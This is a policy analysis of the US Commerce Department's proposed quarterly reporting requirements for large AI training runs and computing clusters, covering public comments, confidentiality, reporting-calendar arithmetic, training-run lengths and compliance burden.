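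Some of MIRI's other questions were more intrusive. It wanted companies to disclose new training methods, security incidents and near-misses, and details of employees who had recently left, especially those who had access to sensitive information.

Industry groups wanted BIS to collect less. In *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), SIIA argued that an overwhelming volume of data could make the reports less valuable to BIS, and asked it to limit its questions to what was critical for national security. CCIA wanted only "essential data points" and surveys that companies could predict. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) that, to report, a company would have to coordinate its lawyers and the people who run its computing infrastructure, build its models, test them and forecast customers'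 demand. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market group, called on BIS to withdraw the rule, partly because it put proprietary information at risk.

The concern about volume is strongest for raw data, because red-teaming can produce a huge number of exchanges with a model and BIS had asked Congress for only three analysts for this work. The concern is weaker for forecasts, testers' profiles and the range of results, which might add only a few pages per company. SIIA's proposal to collect only what was relevant to "national defense" would not have excluded much, because BIS had defined that interest to include reliability, cybersecurity and dangerous abilities.

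### Confidentiality and data security

Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act bars disclosure of information that the President deems confidential or for which the company requests confidential treatment. The President can lift the ban if secrecy would harm the national defense. Anyone who wilfully violates the ban faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

BIS deems all survey answers confidential, so companies don't have to request confidentiality. BIS explained when it issued its general survey rule in the Federal Register (2015) that the President's power to permit disclosure has passed to the Commerce Secretary and from there to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS. The same notice distinguishes this use of "confidential" from the security classification of that name, so deeming a report confidential would not have made it subject to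 the government's rules for handling classified documents.

Companies worried about the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), under which anyone can request federal records. CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for the reports to be exempt, and SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether they would be. FOIA's Exemption 3 already lets agencies withhold records that another statute protects. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Used by Federal Departments and Agencies in Conjunction with Exemption 3*, the Commerce Department cited section 705(d) for this purpose four times in fiscal year 2025.

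Courts appear not to have settled whether section 705(d) qualifies under Exemption 3. The U.S. Department of Justice's list of statutes that courts have accepted under the exemption includes a different part of the Defense Production Act, on foreign investment, but not section 705(d). The wording of section 705(d) is still a strong basis for withholding the reports, and FOIA separately protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The explicit statement that industry wanted would have made BIS's position clear, but it could not have secured the exemption, because Exemption 3 depends on a statute and an agency can't create one by regulation.

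BIS wanted the information for decisions about defense, and the Center for AI Policy suggested regular meetings with the Defense Department's AI office. But BIS didn't explain which agencies could see which information. METR asked for guidelines, and MIRI proposed three levels of secrecy. The strictest would cover secret training methods, the locations of weights and details of cybersecurity. At the second level, BIS could share the results of tests for dangerous abilities with selected agencies, such as the AI Safety Institute. At the third, it could handle low-risk general information less strictly.

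Commenters also objected to sending sensitive material by email. SIIA pointed out that encrypting an attachment helps little if the sender emails the password separately and an attacker gets into the inbox. It preferred something like the online portal that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency uses to collect statements from software suppliers, with the data kept in an isolated system. The Center for AI Policy recommended an encrypted file-sharing platform. METR would accept email if BIS published an encryption key so that only authorised staff could read the messages.

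BIS had specified email for only the notifications and the statements that a company had nothing to report. Its questions would have come with instructions for submitting the detailed answers. BIS generally uses an electronic survey system for its industrial surveys, so the most sensitive material might never have gone by email. But a competitor or foreign government could have learned from even a brief notification that a company planned a very large training run within six months.

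The detailed answers would also have given a single agency descriptions of how the leading US developers protected their weights. Raw red-team data would have increased the damage from a leak, since it can include working jailbreaks and the dangerous answers they produced. MIRI acknowledged that foreign governments might try to steal the information, but argued that BIS should secure it well rather than collect too little.

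## Whether quarterly notice could catch a training run in progress

BIS chose a quarterly schedule to get "timely information" while giving companies a regular timetable they could plan around. The largest training runs on public record lasted about three months, roughly the gap between reports, so a run could have started and finished between two reporting dates. BIS might still have heard about it beforehand, because companies also had to report their plans.

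### The reporting calendar

The proposed rule in the Federal Register set four notification dates a year. BIS labelled each date by the quarter that had just ended, and each notification had to cover the six months ahead.

| Notification due | Quarter just ended | Planned activities covered until |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | October to December | 15 July |
| 15 April | January to March | 15 October |
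| 15 July | April to June | 15 January |
| 15 October | July to September | 15 April |

These dates are 90 to 92 days apart. Because the planning horizon is twice as long as that gap, a run planned well in advance would have appeared in two notifications before it began. For example, a company that knew by spring that it would start training on 1 September would have told BIS on 15 April, 139 days before the start, and again on 15 July, 48 days before.

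After the notification came the questions, with these deadlines:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| BIS sends its questions | No limit |
| The company answers them | 30 calendar days from receipt |
| The company completes an incomplete notification or answer | 14 calendar days, repeated until it is complete |
| The company answers clarifying questions | 7 calendar days, with an extension on request |

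The lack of a deadline for BIS matters because a company's 30 days to answer questions began only when it received them. Suppose a company sent its notification on 15 April and BIS took two weeks to reply with questions. The answers would have been due on 29 May. If BIS then took two weeks to read them and found gaps, a complete version would have been due on 26 June. If BIS took another week to ask for clarification, the company would have had until 10 July to respond, five days before its next notification was due.

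None of these delays is long for an office whose industrial studies usually took two to three years. BIS could have shortened the cycle by preparing standard questions in advance and sending them the day a notification arrived. This would have been fairly easy because BIS had already set the four main topics.

A company with nothing more to report would have had to say so in seven consecutive quarterly statements, due on the same dates as notifications, before its duty ended. If its last notification was on 15 April 2025, for example, the statements would have run from July 2025 to January 2027. A new training run during that period would have restarted the count.

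Companies BIS already knew about would have had to give a regular yes-or-no answer in the statements. A company that had never filed would not have had to send them, so BIS couldn't have told whether such a company had nothing to report or had missed the deadline.

### Runs that start and finish between two dates

BIS described the contents of a notification in two ways. In the preamble, it wrote that companies would report activities that "occurred during that quarter" as well as those planned for the next six months. In the regulation itself, the instruction on what to include covers only activities "planned in the six months following notification". In BIS's example, likewise, a notification due on 15 April should include all activities planned until 15 October.

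A company with nothing to report on 15 October could decide on and begin an 89-day training run the next day. The run would finish on 13 January, two days before the next notification was due. Under the preamble, the company would report the run on 15 January because it had happened during the quarter. Under a narrow reading of the regulation, the company might never have to report the run, because by then it would no longer be planned or under way.

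BIS probably meant the preamble's version, and parts of the regulation support it. A company would have had to notify BIS if it "engages in" an applicable activity as well as if it planned one. The paragraph on affirmations refers to "the quarter covered by a notification", which makes little sense if notifications cover only planned activities. But only the regulation would have been binding, so a company that wanted to keep a run secret would have had an argument that it could. BIS could have removed the ambiguity in the final rule by requiring companies to list every applicable activity since their last notification.

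The preamble's version had its own, smaller flaw. Each notification was due two weeks after a quarter ended and covered only that quarter. A company that decided on and finished a run between 1 and 14 January could therefore have followed the preamble strictly and not reported the run until 15 April, at least 91 days after it ended.

### How long large training runs last

Epoch AI publishes estimates of how long developers trained more than 150 notable models. The table includes every model on that list with more than 10^25 training operations:

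| Model | Developer | Published | Training operations | Days of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 |
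| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 |

Only Grok 3 exceeded BIS's threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's separate list of large models gives a higher figure for Grok 3, 4.6 × 10^26. The other five runs would not have been reportable, but they show how long developers were willing to train their biggest models.

All six runs lasted between 89 and 104 days, although the largest used about 30 times as many operations as the smallest. Grok 3 used about 17 times as many operations as GPT-4 but finished training in five fewer days. As developers acquired faster clusters, they mostly used them to train bigger models in about the same time.

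A training run longer than 92 days must include a reporting date, so the runs for GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large could not have fallen entirely between two reporting dates, though those for Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 could have. Run lengths varied much more in the next tier down of language models in Epoch AI's data, those trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 operations. They ranged from 21 days for a production model in ByteDance's MegaScale project to 180 days for Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

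In a separate analysis of 38 frontier language models released since 2020, Epoch AI found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Models counted as frontier if they were among the five largest by training operations at release. The analysis could include only models with an estimated training time, so it provides little evidence about developers that keep such details secret.

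Epoch AI expects the growth to stop at around nine months because a developer that starts too early gets stuck with outdated chips and methods. Suppose the developer has to finish by a certain date and starts L years before it. A longer run gives the chips more time to work, but the chips and methods available at the start are less efficient. If efficiency grows at a continuous rate g per year, the useful training per dollar is proportional to

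L × e^(−gL),

which is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed by a factor of 3 each year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. Together, that is a factor of 4.05, so g = ln 4.05 ≈ 1.4 and the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

Epoch AI's confidence interval for this ceiling on run length is 6.1 to 14.2 months, and its central estimate is that frontier runs will reach the ceiling around May 2027. The formula works better as an upper limit than as a description of how developers choose run length. It assumes smooth progress and the same chips throughout a run, but developers can add chips partway through and also worry about a competitor releasing first.

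Quarterly reporting would have worked better with longer training runs. A run of 8.6 months includes two or three reporting dates, so BIS could have asked about it more than once during training.

There is less evidence for 2026, because Epoch AI's table of run lengths ends in July 2025. If runs had kept lengthening by a factor of 1.4 a year from Grok 3's 90 days, the largest would have taken about 165 days by December 2026. However, gw (2026) wrote in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that outside estimates usually put the largest runs at three to four months. Either run lengths are growing more slowly or outsiders are still relying on older figures. A four-month run would always include a reporting date, but some three-month runs would not.

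### The chance of a reporting date falling in time

BIS gave no such odds in the draft, so the percentages here were calculated for this report from the draft's dates. They are based on the assumptions that every gap is 91 days and that a company is equally likely to decide on a run on any day of the quarter.

If a company decides on a run P days before starting it, the chance that a reporting date falls before the start is

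min(1, P/91).

The chance that a quarterly reporting date falls within the lead time is about 8 per cent if the lead time is a week and 33 per cent if it is 30 days. A lead time of 91 days or more is certain to include one.

If a company starts a training run the same day it decides on it, and the run lasts L days, up to 91, the probability that a reporting date falls within the run is L/91. Even if BIS sends its detailed questions immediately, a company that takes its full 30 days to respond will answer before the run ends with a probability of only (L − 30)/91, or zero for runs shorter than 30 days. If BIS takes two weeks to send the questions, the probability drops to (L − 44)/91, or zero for runs shorter than 44 days.

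| Length of unplanned run | Reporting date falls during the run | Answers due before it ends, questions sent at once | Answers due before it ends, questions sent after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 60 days | 66% | 33% | 18% |
| 90 days | 99% | 66% | 51% |

The 89-day run that starts on 16 October is unusual. An unplanned run of that length starting on a random day would have only about a 2 per cent chance of missing every reporting date. A run is much more likely to end before detailed answers are due. About a third of 90-day runs would do so, even if BIS sent its questions immediately.

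Lead time improves both figures. For a run of L days planned P days ahead, the chance that BIS has the answers before the run ends rises to (P + L − 30)/91, up to a maximum of 1. Planning 30 days ahead offsets the 30 days the company has to answer, which raises the chance for a 60-day run from 33 to 66 per cent.

Companies almost certainly plan their biggest runs much further ahead than that. A 90-day run on tens of thousands of chips requires a reserved cluster, prepared data and a tested design. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes the final run as the last step, after a company has run experiments at various scales, generated synthetic data and trained models it never releases. The company would therefore have a plan to report well before the final run began. If it reported honestly, BIS would nearly always have known about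 a frontier run before it started.

A company that didn't want to disclose a training run could have used the quarterly schedule to delay doing so. BIS hadn't defined when an activity counted as planned, so the company could have prepared a run all summer and put off the formal decision until 16 October, the day after a report was due. More frequent reporting dates would have shortened this delay, but a clear definition of a plan would have addressed the problem more directly. For example, BIS could have treated a run as planned once the company had reserved the chips for it.

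### Large clusters and short runs

The odds are worse for runs just above the threshold, because a large cluster can finish them quickly. A cluster exactly at BIS's own threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at its theoretical maximum, needs

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days,

to perform 10^26 operations. No cluster reaches its maximum during training, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The share of the maximum that a training run achieves is its utilisation. At 40 per cent, the same cluster needs about 29 days.

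Forty per cent is a reasonable assumption, but the real figure could be much lower. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports roughly 39 to 42 per cent for two small language models trained on up to 160 of Nvidia's GH200 chips. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports only 21 per cent for pre-training another small model on up to 512 older A100s. These runs used far fewer chips than a frontier run. A frontier developer has more money at stake in using its chips well, but also more connections between them that can slow the work or fail.

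The next table applies these figures to clusters of different sizes. At 16-bit precision, the largest has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, as does Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle.

| Cluster's maximum speed | At 100% utilisation | At 40% | At 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the cluster threshold | 23 days | 58 days | 110 days |
| Exactly the threshold | 11.6 days | 29 days | 55 days |
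| Seven times the threshold | 1.7 days | 4.1 days | 7.9 days |

A company could complete a reportable run in four days if it used the whole of the largest cluster. If the run was not planned in advance, the chance that a reporting date would fall during it is less than 5 per cent. If the company decided on the run a week ahead, the chance that a reporting date would fall between the decision and the end of the run is still only about 12 per cent.

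For a run this short, a week of planning is plausible. A company that already owns the cluster doesn't have to buy or rent anything, and might treat the run as an experiment. Denain and Wu found that experiments and other preparatory work take up most of the computing that companies use for research and development. As clusters grow, more of that work could exceed 10^26 operations without anyone in the company regarding it as a major project.

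A four-day run would be at the bottom of the reportable range, and its model would usually be weaker than the company's main one. BIS could not have assumed this, however, since Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with some models that took fewer than 10^26 operations. The wording of the regulation also matters most for such a short run, because BIS would have learned of it within a few months under the preamble but might never have learned of it under the narrow reading.

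A quarterly rule with a six-month horizon was therefore well suited to revealing the existence of the multi-month training runs that BIS had in mind in 2024. It would have been much less reliable for short runs on very large clusters, because detecting them depended almost entirely on whether companies also had to report past activity.

### Plans that change between reports

A notification shows what a company planned on the day it sent the email. Suppose a company told BIS in July about a run planned for September, then in August doubled the number of operations and replaced much of the training data. BIS could require corrections only if a notification or answer was "incomplete when filed". The July notification was complete when filed, so the company could have waited to report the changes until 15 October, when the run might have been half finished.

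The short notification would often have remained accurate because it didn't need to include a run's size. The detailed answers were more likely to become outdated, especially those about a planned run's security or purpose. BIS could have required companies to update an answer if something important changed, but the proposed rule didn't do so.

A run can also become reportable after it has begun. Suppose that on 15 October a company is training a model that it expects to finish with 8 × 10^25 operations, so it has nothing to report. In November, the results look good and the company extends the run to 2 × 10^26, finishing in December. BIS would learn of the run on 15 January at the earliest.

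A large run can cross the threshold early. At a constant speed, Grok 3 would have passed 10^26 operations after about 26 of its 90 days of training. xAI presumably planned from the start to train far beyond that, so the plan would have triggered its duty to report. A company that decides week by week whether to continue has no such clear plan, and could plausibly say that it intended to stop below the threshold until the day it decided to go past it.

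### Post-training and the pace of releases

Run lengths such as Grok 3's 90 days are a poor guide to how much a model improves after pre-training. *EngGPT2* gives an unusually detailed timetable, though for a model trained with less than a thousandth of the operations in BIS's threshold. Pre-training took about 23 days, training on long texts 20 hours, an intermediate stage 7 days, and post-training around 10 days. Pre-training accounted for 97 per cent of the operations but only a little over half of the roughly 41 days, so a count of operations would barely have reflected the later stages.

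Post-training has had a big effect on what the largest developers' models can do. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o3, which had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan describes as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Those skills are close to the biological and cyber abilities BIS wanted to know about.

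According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's own loss data show little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The post concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to models that reason before answering, apart from GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of text, so the comparison is rough, but a large difference in pre-training would probably have been visible.

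A company could have used post-training to make a model BIS already knew about much more capable without a new reportable run, if the post-training stayed below the threshold and BIS did not add its operations to those of pre-training.

One round of pre-training can also lead to several products. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* says that most of OpenAI's models are modifications of one another, built on a few base models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5. The exact relationships are secret, so the post's account of them is a best guess. If BIS had received one notification for each base model, it would have had to ask separately which models the company had made from it and how dangerous each was.

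By late 2026, releases were coming much more often than once a quarter. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Under BIS's calendar, the release would have come 34 days after the 15 October notification and 58 days before the January one. Even if BIS had sent questions on the day of the October notification, the answers would have been due on 14 November, four days before the release.

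Not every release brings new dangers. Neon scored only one point higher than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, on Artificial Analysis's main index, and its biggest advantages were lower cost and greater speed. The release doesn't make clear whether Neon had its own pre-training run. A report for every new model name would have included many small updates, while a report for every large training run would have left BIS to find out later which updates mattered.

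Pre-training has become important again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. At the newer rate, loss falls as much in one quarter as it previously did in about 21 months. Quarterly reporting would therefore have left BIS much further behind in 2026 than in 2024, when it proposed the rule.

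That pace may not last. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then benefited from two years of accumulated research all at once. gw puts five to six months between the base model that OpenAI finished around March 2026 and the one behind GPT-6.2. If so, OpenAI's major pre-training runs were still far enough apart for quarterly reports to cover them separately, but the post-trained models in between came out too quickly for that.

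### Learning what a model can do

BIS could have learned from a notification three months before a run that a model was coming, but not what it would be able to do. It would have received red-team results in the company's detailed answers, probably in the round after testing finished. For a test completed on a random day, the results would have arrived about 76 days later on average, with a range of 30 to 121 days. This assumes that BIS sent its questions immediately after the next reporting date and that the company took the full 30 days allowed to answer.

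BIS might not have received the result if the company had no further reportable runs. Here too the preamble differs from the regulation. Under the preamble, a company that no longer met the reporting requirements would have had to affirm that there were no "additions, updates, or changes" to its last report. A newly discovered ability to help with biological weapons would surely be an update. Under the regulation, the company would have had to affirm only that it had no applicable activities. It could truthfully have done so while testing, improving and releasing a model it had finished training the previous quarter. BIS was to send questions after a company notified it of applicable activities, so the affirmation would not have prompted any.

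This gap would have mattered less for companies that train large models continuously, because each new run would have brought another round of questions, in which BIS could also have asked about older models. It would have mattered more for a developer that trained one large model and spent the next year refining it.

Suppose the run planned for 1 September lasts 95 days, as GPT-4's did, and ends on 5 December. BIS would have known about the run four and a half months before it began, but might have had to wait until ten weeks after it ended to learn what the model could do. The October notification falls on the 44th day of the run, and if BIS sent questions immediately, the answers would be due by 14 November. Those answers would include tests of the partly trained model only if the company had done such tests and BIS had asked for them. Tests of the finished model would come up in the January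 round, with answers due on 14 February.

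## The dispute over how often to report

In their comments to BIS, trade associations and at least one leading developer asked for reports less often than quarterly, mainly because of the work involved. Groups concerned with AI safety generally accepted the quarterly schedule, but several wanted companies to report some events within days.

### Annual, semi-annual or quarterly

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for annual reports. It didn't think BIS had justified a quarterly schedule, and expected the reports to take up the time of many technical experts. CCIA and SIIA would have accepted annual or semi-annual reports. CCIA also wanted companies to have 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's questions, and warned that BIS would have to review large amounts of information quickly. SIIA worried about the effect on start-ups. It also wanted BIS to align its requirements with those being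 developed abroad, such as the European Union's, so that companies wouldn't have to duplicate work.

A few leading developers sent their own comments. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024), written for the Institute for Law & AI, reports that Anthropic asked for semi-annual reports and more time to answer questions. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security and to limit how it used that information. Bullock mentions no request from OpenAI about how often to report, and found no developer that opposed mandatory reporting in principle.

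The Center for AI Policy supported the quarterly schedule. MIRI called it "generally appropriate" and apparently regarded six months as the longest acceptable interval. Anthropic had requested that same interval, so annual reporting was the only option that appealed to one side but was unacceptable to the other. METR and the Center for Data Innovation took no position on frequency.

Four other groups accepted regular reports but wanted BIS to learn of some developments sooner. Chaudhry, writing for FLI, proposed adding to the quarterly reports and requiring some news within a week. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, suggested a five-day deadline for reporting certain advances. *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the youth movement Encode Justice, called a quarterly survey adequate in general but proposed that BIS be able to ask questions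 at other times. The think tank IAPS made a similar request in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, because quarterly reports might miss sudden breakthroughs.

### The estimate of 5,000 hours

In the Federal Register (2024), BIS estimated that the new survey would take 5,000 hours a year "aggregated across all new respondents". It didn't explain how it reached this figure or say how many companies it assumed. The trade groups divided the 5,000 hours by 15, BIS's highest estimate of the number of companies above the thresholds, which gives 333 hours a year per company, or about 83 per quarterly report.

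The 333-hour figure is the lowest average consistent with BIS's estimate, because it divides the total hours among the largest number of companies, but the Chamber described it as the maximum BIS expected a company to spend. If only five companies had to report, each would spend an average of 1,000 hours a year, or 250 per report. The word "new" also makes the estimate uncertain, since BIS may have left out the companies that had already answered its January survey.

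All three trade groups called the estimate too low. CCIA wrote that it "vastly underestimates" the work, SIIA cited its members' experience, and the Chamber said it had surveyed its members. None gave an alternative figure, which weakens their case because some of their members had probably completed the January survey and could have said how long it took. BIS also offered no evidence for its estimate.

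The Center for AI Policy agreed with BIS that compliance would cost little compared with developing a large model or running a cluster. If staff time costs $200 an hour, a year of reporting, at 333 hours, would cost about $67,000. A training run just above the threshold would cost about $140 million at 2024 prices, so reporting would add about 0.05 per cent. Even if BIS had underestimated the hours by a factor of ten, reporting would add about 0.5 per cent.

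Besides costing money, reporting would take up the time of the few people who know how a model was tested or how its weights are protected, and a report might fall due just when they were preparing a release. Most of this work is in answering BIS's questions. Bullock's description of the rule as requiring little more than "an e-mail or two" every few months fits only the notifications.

SIIA's concern about start-ups is less convincing, because few companies that could afford a training run or computing cluster above the thresholds would lack the staff to describe it.

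How much time a longer interval would save depends on what the work consists of. Suppose each report takes F hours regardless of its content, for coordination and legal review, and describing a year's new developments takes C hours in total, however many reports they are divided among. With n reports a year, the annual work is

nF + C.

BIS did not separate the hours each report would take from the hours companies would spend each year however often they reported. If each report takes 40 hours, the fixed yearly work has to take 173 hours for the total to reach 333 with quarterly reports. Semi-annual reports would then take 253 hours a year and annual reports 213. Moving from quarterly to semi-annual reports would save about a quarter of the work. It would save half only if there were no fixed yearly work, which would mean that companies rewrote everything from scratch each time.

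BIS could have reduced the work without making reports less frequent, by letting owners simply affirm that a cluster was still running, as CCIA proposed, or by standardising its questions, as OpenAI wanted. Chaudhry suggested that the first report describe a company's safety and security measures and all its applicable activities to date, and that later reports cover changes to those measures. FLI wanted more information than the trade groups did, but Chaudhry's plan would also have avoided some repetition.

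CCIA was right that BIS would have had a lot to read. Fifteen companies reporting quarterly would have produced 60 sets of answers a year. BIS had asked Congress for three analysts, who would each have had 20 sets to read a year, or about five each quarter. They could probably manage this if the answers were short and followed a common format, but not if each set came with thousands of pages of test transcripts.

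Giving companies 60 days to answer would have eased the burden on their specialists, but it would have halved the chance of BIS having detailed answers before the end of an unplanned 90-day run, from 66 to 33 per cent, even if BIS sent its questions immediately. It would also have left little time between the answers and the next quarterly notification. For example, if BIS took two weeks to send questions after a 15 April notification, the answers would have been due on 28 June, 17 days before the next notification.

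### Intervals and the six-month horizon

The trade groups discussed the interval almost entirely in terms of burden, but it also determines how much warning BIS would get. If a company has planned a run at least as far ahead as the six-month planning horizon, the shortest possible warning is

planning horizon − reporting interval.

With quarterly reports, the minimum notice before a training run is about three months. With semi-annual reports it is zero, and with annual reports some runs would begin without any advance notice.

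| Interval | Notices covering each future date | Warning of a run planned six months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | Two | Three to six months |
| Semi-annual | One | Up to six months, but possibly a day |
| Annual | One for half the year, none for the other half | Up to six months for half the year, none for the other half |

Suppose a company reports only on 15 January each year and already has firm plans to start a 90-day training run on 1 August. The January notice would not include the run, because it covers plans only until 15 July. The run would end in late October, about 11 weeks before the next notice. BIS would learn of it from that notice only if companies had to report past activity, and the draft regulation did not make clear whether they did.

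Semi-annual notices in January and July would have covered every date once. But BIS would have had six months' warning of a run starting on 14 July and perhaps only one day's warning of a run starting on 16 July. Companies would also have had no scheduled opportunity to correct a plan. If a company told BIS in January about a run planned for June and then tripled the run's size in March, BIS might not have found out until July. With quarterly reports, BIS could have asked about the change after the April notification.

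BIS could have preserved three months' warning under a semi-annual schedule by extending the planning horizon to nine months, but none of the three trade groups proposed this. A longer horizon would have made the notices less accurate, and MIRI already doubted that developers could predict all their activities six months ahead. MIRI suggested monitoring the accuracy of their predictions. Quarterly reports would also have helped with this, because BIS would have received two forecasts for each date and could have compared them with each other and with what happened.

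Annual reporting makes more sense for some of BIS's other purposes. An official deciding whether the defense industry has enough suppliers of AI models doesn't need to know about each training run before it starts. Annual reports would also be enough for a cluster that has been running unchanged for a year. BIS could have asked for annual reports on existing clusters and quarterly reports on training runs. This would also have fitted the executive order, which called for reporting "on an ongoing basis" only in its paragraph on model developers.

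MIRI wanted BIS to adjust the reporting interval in proportion to the typical length of large training runs. It didn't give a ratio, but in 2024 a quarter was roughly as long as a typical large run. If runs lengthened to the nine months or so that Epoch AI expects to be the limit, the same ratio would allow nine months between reports, which is longer than both the planning horizon and MIRI's own six-month limit. MIRI also expected that shorter intervals might become necessary as AI began to speed up research and models gained more from inference compute. It acknowledged that the length of a training run might then no longer be the main thing to measure.

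The typical length is also a poor guide to the runs most likely to escape notice, which are the short ones. Because a cluster at the reporting threshold could finish a reportable run so quickly, Chaudhry suggested that 10^19 operations per second might be a better cluster threshold than 10^20. At that speed, a run of 10^26 operations takes

10^26 ÷ 10^19 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

With a reporting threshold of 10^19 operations per second, a cluster too small to report would also have been too slow to complete a reportable training run between two quarterly dates. But only about 10,000 H100s are needed to reach that speed at 16-bit precision, so many more owners would have had to report.

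### Starting a run just after a report

MIRI worried that fixed reporting dates might give developers "bad incentives" to start risky runs right after filing a report. A run that began on 16 October wouldn't have to be reported until January. Longer intervals would strengthen the incentive, since a developer reporting annually could wait almost a year to report a new run.

The six-month horizon would have made this harder to exploit, because a company that already planned the run would have had to disclose it on 15 October. The company could have benefited from the timing only by deciding on the run at the last moment, delaying the formal decision until after the report, or lying.

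A developer would also have gained little under the draft rule by timing a run to delay its notice. BIS could not have stopped the run, so a delay would mainly have postponed some questions and reduced the risk of a leak. If holding back a run left 100,000 H100s idle for two weeks, it would cost about $67 million at $2 per chip-hour, although the company could use at least some of them for other work. MIRI gave no evidence that developers had ever timed a run to avoid a report. The incentive to do so would matter much more if the government could halt a run after receiving a notice.

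As a remedy, MIRI proposed that companies notify BIS promptly, for example within one business week, if they unexpectedly decided to train a model above the threshold. The reporting delay would then depend little on when in the quarter a company made its decision. A company that decided on 16 October would have to report by about 23 October instead of 15 January.

This would still have left some room for evasion, because the week would have started with the formal decision, which a company could have delayed until the day the run began. On a very large cluster, the company could then have finished a four-day run before the notice was due. Requiring companies to notify BIS before starting any reportable run would have closed this gap, because the start of a run is much easier to date than a decision. But a company willing to hide a run entirely could have ignored either deadline.

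### Reporting within days of an event

MIRI also wanted prompt reports of departures from a company's stated plans and of particularly important or risky developments. Other commenters chose different events:

| Commenter | What would prompt a report | Timing | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | An unplanned run above the threshold, a change of plans or an important development | Promptly, for example within one business week | The company |
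| Chaudhry | A dual-use capability that no one would reasonably have expected from the company's planned activities | Within one week of discovery | The company |
| Palisade Research | A major improvement in capability with imminent implications for national defense | Within five days | The company |
| Encode Justice | A request from BIS around a large training run or before a public release | Within two weeks before or after a run, or two weeks before a release | BIS |
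| IAPS | A request from BIS outside the quarterly schedule | When BIS asks | BIS |

Encode Justice supported its proposal with a press report that one of the largest developers had given its safety team only nine days to test a new model before release. After the release, the team reviewed the model again and judged it unsafe, although employees disagreed about the reason. Encode Justice calculated that BIS might have waited up to two and a half months to learn of such an incident. Under the draft's deadlines, it could have waited longer, because the next notification might be three months away and the company would then have had another 30 days to answer questions.

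BIS probably didn't need a new power to ask questions off schedule, since it had sent the January 2024 survey without one. But Encode Justice's two-week window before releases would have worked only if companies also had to announce them in advance, so that BIS knew a release was coming.

These groups wanted prompt reports in addition to the regular ones. BIS could also have used prompt reports to make less frequent regular ones acceptable, for example by requiring semi-annual reports plus immediate notice of unplanned runs and important changes. That might have suited both Anthropic and MIRI. BIS would have been better informed about sudden changes than under the draft rule, and companies would have answered two fewer rounds of routine questions a year.

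Prompt reporting depends on a clear definition of the event that triggers it. MIRI's proposed trigger, an unplanned run, is relatively easy to define, because a company can count operations and BIS can later compare the count with records of how the cluster was used. Chaudhry's definition is harder to apply because it depends on what one would "reasonably" have expected. It would also have let a company that expected its next model to help with cyberattacks wait more than a week to report that the model did so. Palisade Research avoided this problem by including expected advances, but a company would still have had to judge which improvements were "major" and which implications were "imminent".

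Such definitions can cause trouble for a long time. A US chemicals law requires companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when they learn that a substance may pose a substantial risk. Decades after Congress passed the law, the manufacturer 3M complained that the guidance was scattered across several documents and left companies confused about what they had to submit. EPA printed the comment in its *Response to Comment for TSCA Section 8(e) Information Collection Request (ICR) Renewal*.

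A broad definition with a short deadline would also have produced false alarms. Suppose 15 companies each run 200 tests for dangerous abilities a month, and 1 per cent of the tests wrongly indicate that a model has one. If companies reported every such result, BIS would receive 360 false alarms a year, compared with 60 sets of quarterly answers. If they repeated those tests first and reported only the results that recurred, the number would fall to about four, assuming the errors were independent. Repeating a multiple-choice test takes hours, but repeating a study with human participants could take longer than the week allowed. BIS could have accepted a provisional report within the week and a confirmed result later.

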